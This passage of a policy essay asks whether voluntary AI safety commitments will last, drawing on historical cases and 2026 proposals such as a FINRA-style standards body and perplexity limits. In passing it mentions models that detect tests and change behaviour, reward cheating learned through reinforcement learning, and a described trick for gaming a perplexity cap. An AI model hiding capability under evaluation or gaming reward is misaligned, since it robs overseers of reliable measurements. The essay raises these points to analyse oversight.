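| Asilomar AI Principles | Y | N | N | N | N | N | P | N | Y | N | ? |
| Google's weapons pledge | N | N | N | N | N | N | Y | N | N | N | ? |
| OECD AI Principles | Y | N | P | N | N | N | Y | P | Y | Y | ? |

Many of these entries are judgement calls. The privacy principles get a P for leverage, for example, because a country that rejected them risked losing data from abroad, though this put no direct pressure on individual companies.

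Six of the cases have had influence or compliance for decades: the privacy principles of 1973, the NIH guidelines, the core internet protocols, robots.txt, the game ratings and INPO. Responsible Care is old enough to qualify, but the evidence that it changed its members' conduct is mostly about accidents. The OECD's AI principles have clear influence but date only from 2019.

### Four pairs

Comparing two similar cases with different outcomes narrows the possible causes, because a feature both cases share can't explain the difference on its own.

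NIH enforced its DNA rules through grants, whereas no funder backed the 2015 statement on genome editing. This leverage may help explain why the DNA rules lasted. But NIH also kept the text of the rules and ran the procedure for changing them, so we can't separate the effect of leverage from the effects of having a steward and open revision.

The nuclear industry set up INPO and the chemical industry set up Responsible Care after disasters, and both programmes had a lasting organisation behind them, so neither feature explains why INPO has the better record. INPO had stricter inspections, outside leverage and far fewer companies to watch. Comparing the two programmes doesn't show how much each of these advantages mattered, though the weak results of Responsible Care's audits suggest that inspection alone isn't enough.

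Internet protocols and robots.txt are both precise, voluntary rules, but people who break the protocols harm themselves, while those who ignore robots.txt can profit. Robots.txt is especially useful evidence because the incentives to follow it changed while its wording stayed nearly the same, so the wording can't explain why compliance fell.

The 1973 privacy code and the industry programmes of the late 1990s covered the same subject in similarly broad terms. Much of the code soon became law, whereas companies wrote the programmes largely to prevent legislation. Pam Dixon, presenting the history she wrote with Gellman, described such efforts as having "faded after regulatory threats fade". The comparison is a little unfair to the programmes because, unlike running a programme, keeping a text costs almost nothing.

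### What each feature seems to do

A feature is necessary if no rule lasts without it, and sufficient if every rule that has it lasts. Fourteen cases can't prove that a feature is necessary or sufficient, but one clear counterexample can disprove either claim.

- General wording can help legislators copy a rule but is neither necessary nor sufficient. The NIH rules and the internet protocols were precise, and many broad AI principles have had little influence.
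- Leverage is helpful, and may be necessary when a rule is costly to follow. All six long-lasting cases had at least some, and most of the failures had none. It isn't sufficient, since Microsoft's browser could make websites send a P3P privacy policy but not an accurate one.
- Open revision is helpful for precise rules, which go out of date quickly. It isn't necessary, because the game ratings and INPO lasted without it.
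- Self-enforcement comes closest to being sufficient, at least once most people follow the rule and for as long as the payoffs stay the same. It isn't necessary.
- A legislative threat helps to start a scheme. It seems largely irrelevant later if something else takes its place, as the console makers' requirements did for game ratings.
- Inspection with penalties is helpful when people can gain by cheating, and unnecessary when cheating mostly hurts the cheat.
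- A steward is helpful but not sufficient. Google had the staff and money to maintain its weapons pledge and deleted it. All six long-lasting cases had a steward for at least part of their history, though the 1973 privacy code was already law before the OECD took up similar principles.
- Absorption into law is not necessary, as the game ratings show. It isn't sufficient for compliance either, since critics still consider the limit on secondary use the weakest part of the Privacy Act.

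Leverage was the feature most closely associated with staying power among demanding rules, and self-enforcement was the one among rules that were easy to follow. But with eight features and so few cases, some of these patterns could easily be coincidences.

### Counting the organisations that died

Survivorship bias is the mistake of working out what makes things last by looking only at the things that lasted. Suppose 100 codes are written, 90 with general wording and 10 with precise wording, and that nine of the general codes and one of the precise codes survive. Both kinds survived at the same rate, one in ten, but someone who studied only the survivors would find that 90 percent had general wording and might conclude that it helped.

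Including failures in the table reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because those failures left good records. A code that three companies signed in 1998 and had forgotten by 2000 is unlikely to appear in any history. Researchers who study international organisations have better records to work from, because yearbooks and treaty collections also list many defunct organisations.

Gray studied 70 organisations that aimed to promote free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. She classified each organisation separately for every year:

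- It was alive if it held at least one meeting and its members traded at least as much as a standard economic model predicted from their size, distance and other ties.
- It was a "zombie" if it was still active but its members traded less than predicted.
- It was dead if the *Yearbook of International Organizations* did not list it or called it inactive.

Across the years, about 52 percent of the organisations were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead. Those counted as zombies may still hold meetings and do useful work of another kind. The Economic Community of West African States, for instance, achieved little on trade but became an important peacekeeping organisation.

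Gray's main explanation for whether an organisation stays alive is the quality and independence of its staff. She couldn't measure quality directly, so she used the extra pay the US State Department gives its employees for living in the organisation's headquarters city. This was zero for Brussels and 50 percent for Freetown, in Sierra Leone. She measured independence on a scale from no central institutions to institutions that take the main decisions. Organisations in more attractive cities and with more independent staff were more likely to be alive.

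Founders who expect an organisation to fail might put it in an unattractive city and give it little power, in which case the poor prospects would have led to those choices. Gray tried to control for this using how similarly the members voted at the United Nations. She also points out that founders can't always foresee what will happen to a city. Guyana was fairly prosperous when the Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM put its headquarters there, but it later became one of the poorest countries in the region.

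In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them, or 39 percent, had ceased to exist by 2015. She counted an organisation as dead after ten years without activity. The average age at death was 23 years. Governments formally dissolved 58 organisations and replaced 61 with a successor, while 40 merged with or joined another organisation and 48 faded away.

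She then used a proportional hazard model, which estimates how each feature changes the risk that an organisation still in existence will end. Three results bear on voluntary rules:

- Each additional member state went with a risk of death about 3 percent lower.
- Technical and scientific organisations had a risk about 40 percent lower than economic ones. When they did end, a successor or a merged body often continued their work.
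- The risk was highest in the first three decades and then levelled off.

The link between membership and survival could run the other way, since successful organisations attract members and failing ones lose them. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's study of the First World War partly avoids this problem by counting members in 1914, before the war. Of the 47 organisations that existed then, the 31 that survived had an average of 14 members and the 16 that died had seven. Only two of the 19 technical organisations died, compared with six of the ten economic ones. The survivors included the bodies that coordinate telegraphs and post, which are still running. Their standards, like internet protocols, are most useful when everyone follows the same ones, so their survival is some further evidence that self-enforcement goes with staying power.

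Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found no single dominant cause of organisations' death or survival. She calls features such as a large membership "probability raisers", which improve an organisation's chances of surviving without being necessary or sufficient. Most of the features in the table are probably best understood the same way.

A third study more directly supports the idea that stewards help. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, analysed 150 international organisations and found that only the size of the secretariat significantly explained which ones died. A large staff may help an organisation survive a crisis, but governments also pay for more staff at organisations they already want to keep.

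### Why an organisation is not a principle

An organisation's work can continue after it closes. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2023) examines 26 major organisations that had closed. Other bodies had taken over at least some of the functions and assets of 21 of them, replacing nine fully and 12 partly. For example, the International Institute of Agriculture effectively stopped work in 1939, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization later took over its field. A principle can survive the loss of its sponsor even more easily, since anyone can copy a text.

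An organisation can also stay busy without achieving much. Gray (2026) warns in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* against treating activity as a measure of effectiveness, and adds that a quiet period can be useful because it keeps an organisation available for later. For example, the OECD's predecessor distributed American aid to Europe after the Second World War and lost its main purpose when the money ran down in the 1950s. But its members kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the OECD, which later wrote two of the most influential texts in this field.

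Voluntary climate initiatives resemble soft law more closely than organisations founded by treaty do. *Ten years of the Paris Agreement*, a study by the Indian research institute CEEW, assessed 203 of them. About 5 percent had met their goals and 39 percent were continuously active. A further 32 percent were only occasionally active and showed no evidence of progress, and over a fifth had stalled or become inactive. Many of the goals are long-term, so it is too early to judge success by the 5 percent figure. But roughly half of the initiatives had lost momentum or never gained it within a decade, which suggests the failures in the table are not unusual.

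### Do people keep rules because the rules ask for little?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, challenge a common reading of the evidence on treaties. Scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes had observed that states usually keep their agreements even though nobody punishes them for breaking one. They blamed most violations on unclear wording, limited resources or unexpected changes, and thought that consultation would work better than punishment. Downs and his co-authors reply with an argument that goes roughly as follows:

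1. States choose which treaties to make, and rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect everyone to break.
2. In a prisoner's dilemma, a more demanding treaty gives each state more to gain by cheating, and this temptation grows faster than the benefit of the treaty.
3. States will keep such a treaty only if cheating would cost them at least as much as they would gain from it.
4. More demanding treaties therefore need heavier punishments.
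5. Where punishment is weak, states will mostly make treaties that ask for little.
6. High compliance with existing treaties therefore doesn't show that states would keep demanding ones without punishment.

"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" compares judging treaties by how often states break them to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that rehearses less can still make few mistakes if it switches to easier music. The paper measures how demanding a treaty is, which it calls depth, by how far the treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

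A model of tariffs illustrates the third and fourth steps. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to lower them. If one cheats, the other punishes it by raising its own tariffs again. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

The costly rules in the table are a good test of this argument, and they fit what Downs and colleagues would predict. Biologists had to build special laboratories under the 1976 NIH rules, nuclear operators have to fix the faults that INPO finds, and a game publisher can lose its main retailers over an Adults Only rating. People generally followed all three rules, and in each case a funder, insurer, regulator or retailer could make refusal expensive. The internet protocols lasted without much punishment, but they don't count against the argument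 because a network has little to gain by breaking them.

The research pause of 1974, which no funder enforced, is only a small exception because it was so short. Some arms treaties are harder to explain. The START agreement on nuclear weapons cut warheads by about 40 percent and had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues admit that such cases exist, but suggest that the collapse of the Soviet Union may have made the cuts less of a sacrifice than they appear.

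One example of a costly rule comes from oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged several times the legal limit. The rules then changed to require separate tanks for ballast water. These tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space, but nearly all owners installed them. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. A missing tank is also much easier to detect than oil dumped at night, so better detection explains some of the compliance.

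The argument explains compliance better than survival. The Privacy Leadership Initiative asked little of its members beyond money and still closed after two years. Undemanding rules are easy to follow, but they may give people little reason to maintain them. Downs and colleagues themselves think that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

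### When the law follows practice

A principle may become law because it was already succeeding, in which case the law doesn't explain its success. Suppose 70 percent of companies follow a rule and the share is rising by 5 percentage points a year. If a legislature makes the rule binding and 80 percent follow it two years later, the law has added nothing to the existing trend.

Downs and colleagues think something similar happened with the Montreal Protocol. They write that most of the cuts in ozone-damaging emissions came before states ratified it, and cite James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that the treaty recorded cuts polluters were already willing to make. This doesn't settle how much the treaty achieved in the long run, because governments later strengthened it into a complete phase-out.

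In several of the technology cases, it is hard to tell how much influence the principles had, because they drew on existing law or practice. The OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines drew on ideas that national laws already shared, and the 2022 standard for robots.txt mostly recorded what search engines were already doing. Tracing the wording from one text to the next can show where a legislature got its language, but not whether it would have passed a similar law without the earlier text.

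One way to separate cause from effect is to look at the parts of a rule that people would not have followed by choice. In the NIH guidelines, these were the restrictions that went beyond what scientists had accepted at Asilomar. Compliance with those restrictions is better evidence that grant conditions had an effect than compliance with the rest.

Governments also make rules binding because a voluntary version has failed, as the American nanomaterials scheme did. A voluntary rule that became law may therefore have been succeeding, or hardly anyone may have been following it, and we can tell which only from evidence of what people did before the law.

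## Whether the historical lessons apply to AI safety commitments

The older cases suggest a prediction about the promises that AI companies have made since 2023:

1. Among older voluntary rules, those with staying power had features that most of the others lacked, above all leverage for costly rules and self-enforcement for easy ones.
2. These features helped to cause the staying power.
3. AI safety commitments are similar enough to the older rules for the same causes to work.
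4. AI safety commitments mostly lack these features.
5. The commitments will therefore fade unless somebody supplies the features.

To "fade" here means to lose compliance. A company could go on publishing a safety framework for decades while promising less in each version.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is best supported for leverage. Of the fourteen older cases, six had at least some leverage, and only those six lasted. If leverage made no difference, a match this exact would happen about once in 3,000 times. But anyone who grades such cases already knows how they ended, which could bias the grades, and three of the six had only partial leverage. If we count only the other three (the NIH guidelines, the game ratings and INPO) as having leverage, the probability that all three would last by chance rises to about 5 percent. Checking eight features would turn up at least one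 coincidence that unlikely about a third of the time.

The case for the second premise therefore rests more on episodes where one thing changed than on counting cases. Compliance with robots.txt weakened when the incentives changed, even though the wording stayed the same. Tanker owners had ignored limits on dumping oil, but they fitted expensive tanks once ports could detain ships that lacked them.

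The fourth premise is less true than it was in 2023. California now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, the European Commission can fine them, and the September 2026 accord adds outside auditors. But outside Europe, hardly anything deters a company from weakening a promise before breaking it. The prediction has already partly come true, since Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted less than two and a half years.

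The third premise, that the cases are alike, is the most doubtful. Gasser argues in *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field* that rules depend on the values and politics around them, which limits how well they transfer. He mainly compares countries, but technologies raise a similar problem. NIH's grants gave it leverage because most academic biologists depended on a few federal funders, and AI companies don't depend on anyone to the same degree.

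AI may also be harder to inspect than earlier technologies. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI, from court rules on sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of frontier companies. Oversight depends on the overseer being able to evaluate the system, but recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour. A nuclear reactor runs the same way whether or not INPO's inspectors are present, although its operators might act differently. Rost concedes that the voluntary commitments are also the most weakly designed of the six, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the design from those of the technology.

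### Speed, rivalry and a short deadline

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, expects AI to have perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. Rules about particular models can go out of date within months. But NIH amended its DNA rules about every three months for several years, and Hassabis suggests updating safety tests "perhaps quarterly to start". The speed of AI is a better reason to have a steward that revises the rules often than to ignore history. History also suggests that the companies bound by a rule should not be the ones revising it.

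Competition makes voluntary commitments harder to sustain. Hassabis describes "an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" between developers. In a repeated game, a larger prize means that players must be more patient for cooperation to last, and a company that expects the winner to pull ahead permanently has little future cooperation to lose. Most of the older cases differed in this respect. The difference makes the pessimistic conclusion more likely, because the burdensome rules in those cases were the ones that needed leverage.

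Some rivals are also beyond the reach of American law. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which almost equalled the best American models, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). Brookings describes a widening divide between the United States and China over AI governance. The privacy principles crossed borders partly because countries that rejected them risked losing access to data, and the risk of losing American customers could put similar pressure on a foreign AI company. Kahn compares this to drug safety, where many countries rely on the American regulator's decisions. He acknowledges that this pressure would not work on a government building a model for its own armed forces, because it does not care whether it can sell the model in the United States.

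The most interesting objection is that AI safety commitments may not need to last for decades. Hassabis thinks that AI with all the cognitive abilities of the brain is "probably only a few short years away". If most of the danger falls in those years, a rule that is unlikely to survive for decades might still last long enough. For example, a rule with a 10 percent chance of being abandoned each year has only a 4 percent chance of lasting thirty years, but a 73 percent chance of lasting three.

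But a company isn't equally likely to abandon a promise every year. It is most likely to do so when keeping the promise costs most, which would be in those few years. The early years of older rules are therefore a better guide than how long the rules lasted. Biologists paused some experiments for about seven months in 1974 without pressure from any funder, and they worked under strict containment rules for nearly four years when their grants depended on it. The Privacy Leadership Initiative, which had no leverage over its members, closed after two years. Leverage seems to matter over short periods too, while commitments may be written into law too late to help.

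### How far AI resembles nuclear power

Nuclear operators policed each other because there were few of them and an accident at one could ruin the rest. Even fewer companies develop frontier AI, and they have begun to have accidents. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI's July breach of Hugging Face had "rattled the AI industry". AI company employees signed a letter around the same time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, whom Fortune also quoted, said the signatories he had talked to wanted companies to have the option of slowing down later with a third party's support, rather than a pause.

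Rival AI companies can cooperate when it benefits them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information through the Frontier Model Forum to catch Chinese competitors training on their models' answers. Each company gains directly from stopping this copying, but a company that slows down for safety may lose customers to the others.

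Government action was also part of the reason one nuclear operator's accident hurt the others. After Three Mile Island, the regulator stopped issuing operating licences to any company for about a year. After the Hugging Face attack, California sued only OpenAI, and other companies went on releasing models. Unless governments respond to one company's accident by restricting all of them, a careful company has less reason to pay for inspecting a careless one. AI companies also compete for customers, which few nuclear operators did in INPO's early years.

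### A standards body on the model of FINRA

In his July essay, Hassabis proposed a standards body for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes and enforces rules, monitors trading for manipulation, licenses professionals and resolves disputes, and that its members fund it through fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules.

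FINRA has leverage because the law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public to belong, so a firm it expels generally loses that business. FINRA's main predecessor began in 1939 with voluntary membership, although members could deny outsiders the discounts they gave each other. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983.

Hassabis's plan would work in stages:

1. The body sets benchmarks that decide which models count as frontier models, and updates them as AI improves.
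2. Companies voluntarily submit such models up to 30 days before release. The body tests them for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception.
3. It develops secret tests of its own, so that companies can't train their models to pass.
4. Once the process has proved "effective and robust", a model must pass it before release in the United States.

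Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. The plan would supply a steward and inspections immediately, but no leverage until the last stage.

The government's role soon became uncertain. In July the Trump administration was reportedly considering a version under the SEC. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by early 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). OpenAI confirmed that the companies were working together (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). The planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google,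 OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

Without the SEC, the body would have neither a law that makes firms join nor a supervisor that can overrule it, and these are what make FINRA hard to ignore. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). If Meta stayed out, the members could do little about it. Rivals that agree privately to slow down might also face more trouble under competition law than rivals that do so under a federal agency.

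FINRA still has critics despite its legal powers. Kahn cites its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, who says its fines are so low that some large firms would rather pay them than pay for compliance. FINRA can label high-risk firms as "restricted", but SLCG Economic Consulting found that it labelled none in the first year, when at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises on securities lawsuits and may gain from such findings, but FINRA's count of zero is a fact.

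Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves, and that someone must also require the company to fix what they find. Dario Amodei would start with a federal agency that could block a model's release from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His plan has the leverage that Hassabis's lacks at first, but it needs an act of Congress.

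### Insurance, government purchasing and computing power

Other parties could put pressure on companies without waiting for a new regulator. In the earlier example, a company would lose $60 million by keeping a promise and $30 million by publishing a weaker version first. To make keeping the promise the less expensive choice, an outside party would have to add more than $30 million to the cost of the weaker version, and it would have to object to the revision itself, not only to a breach.

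An insurer could hold an AI company to its safety framework by covering the company only while it follows a named version. If cover cost $100 million a year without those safeguards and $60 million with them, weakening the framework would cost the company an extra $40 million a year, so it would have a financial reason to keep its promise. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) has this kind of influence over nuclear operators because they have few other insurers to choose from.

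Insurers are a long way from having leverage over AI companies. They have few past losses to base prices on, and one widely used model could cause many claims at once. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies, and an insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect it. A rich AI company can also go without insurance unless the law requires it. Insurers can gain leverage only if courts or legislators first make companies pay for the harm they cause.

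Governments could write safety conditions into their contracts. The most useful precedent is NIH's rule that an institution taking any of its money for DNA research must follow the guidelines in all such research. A similar clause could require a supplier to apply its safeguards to every model it trains, not only the one the government buys, and to get approval before weakening them. But a company that earns $20 million from an agency will give up the contract if complying would lose it $30 million. Government contracts can also give companies a reason to drop safety promises. Google's ban on weapons work limited the military contracts it could take, and Google dropped the ban.

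Every frontier developer needs huge amounts of computing power. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals for cloud companies to check who their customers are, keep records of large training runs, verify what customers report and cut off those who break the rules. Cloud companies would then be in a position like Cloudflare's between websites and crawlers. But Google owns its data centres and designs its own chips, and other large cloud companies have invested in the developers they supply. These companies would be reluctant to enforce the rules unless the law required it.

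Computing power used in training is also becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari gives the example of an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ operations of training but might take only 10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold, if the model spends longer on each answer. Ansari also rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling models in use. The basic technology for 15 is already in commercial service, but none was adequate against a capable state running its own models.

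### A limit on perplexity

OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 would limit capability more directly. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage that it has not seen. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model assigns a probability to every possible next one. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually came, p₂ to the second, and so on for N tokens, then

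log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69. Lower scores are better. Developers also call this number the pretraining loss, because the first stage of training, pretraining, consists of lowering it. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), OpenAI's scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

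Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, reads the proposal as a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits".

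Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and called the measure an excellent research tool, but argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The measure does not account for reinforcement learning, the stage that follows pretraining. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives Anthropic's figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

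| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own dangers because a model may learn to win rewards by cheating.

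A limit could still slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that, among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best overall. If this held for the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the pace, but Ivanov doubts that the result would apply to them directly.

### What outsiders could check

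*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports a limit as one measure among several, but suggests how a company might cheat. A model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Suppose half a percent of the tokens in a test contain a z, and a company trains its model to give each of them a probability of about one in 500 million. That adds about 0.1 to the score, so a model that would otherwise score 0.76 would score 0.86, above a minimum of 0.80.

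An outside tester who could see the probabilities for each token would notice this trick at once. The tester would need access to the raw model and a secret set of texts, the same for every company. Otherwise each company could choose a test that suited it, and the scores would not be comparable. Pachocki himself acknowledges this weakness. Larsen and colleagues still think that because perplexity is at least a definite number, it is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

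The tanker rules worked once inspectors had only to look for a ballast tank. An auditor could similarly check whether a monitor covers every AI agent a company runs, how many employees can copy a model's weights, or whether outside evaluators have the access they were promised. A company can't fake these safeguards with a better-written policy, but they don't show when a model has become too dangerous to build. A limit on capability would still need tests of the finished model, and Rost's worry about models that recognise a test matters most for those tests.

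### A first stage or a way to delay the law?

Supporters of voluntary commitments see them as a way to learn what works before making it compulsory. Marchant and Gutierrez call soft law an "agile and effective" approach to AI in the subtitle of *Soft law 2.0*. Google DeepMind and Anthropic argue that industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, can prevent a race to the bottom (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). California's law supports this view, since legislators took the idea of a safety framework from the companies two years after the first frameworks appeared.

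Others expect voluntary schemes to take the place of law. The technology analyst Carmi Levy told a trade publication that Hassabis's plan was a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry racing ahead regardless of harm. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, gave the critics some evidence when he praised the plan as better than direct government regulation of frontier AI. The critics' best precedent is American privacy law, because weak voluntary codes helped to keep Congress from legislating and then collapsed.

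Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, criticised Hassabis's plan for being voluntary. Bengio understood the pragmatic argument for it, but said that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system.

Hassabis's plan has no such roadmap. He writes that formal rules "could quickly follow" once the tests have been shown to work, but he doesn't say who would decide this or by when. FINRA's predecessor took 44 years to go from voluntary to compulsory membership, far longer than Hassabis thinks the world has. A founding agreement could set a date for the voluntary stage to end and name an official outside the industry to judge the tests. A company that only wanted to delay the law would have good reason to refuse both terms.
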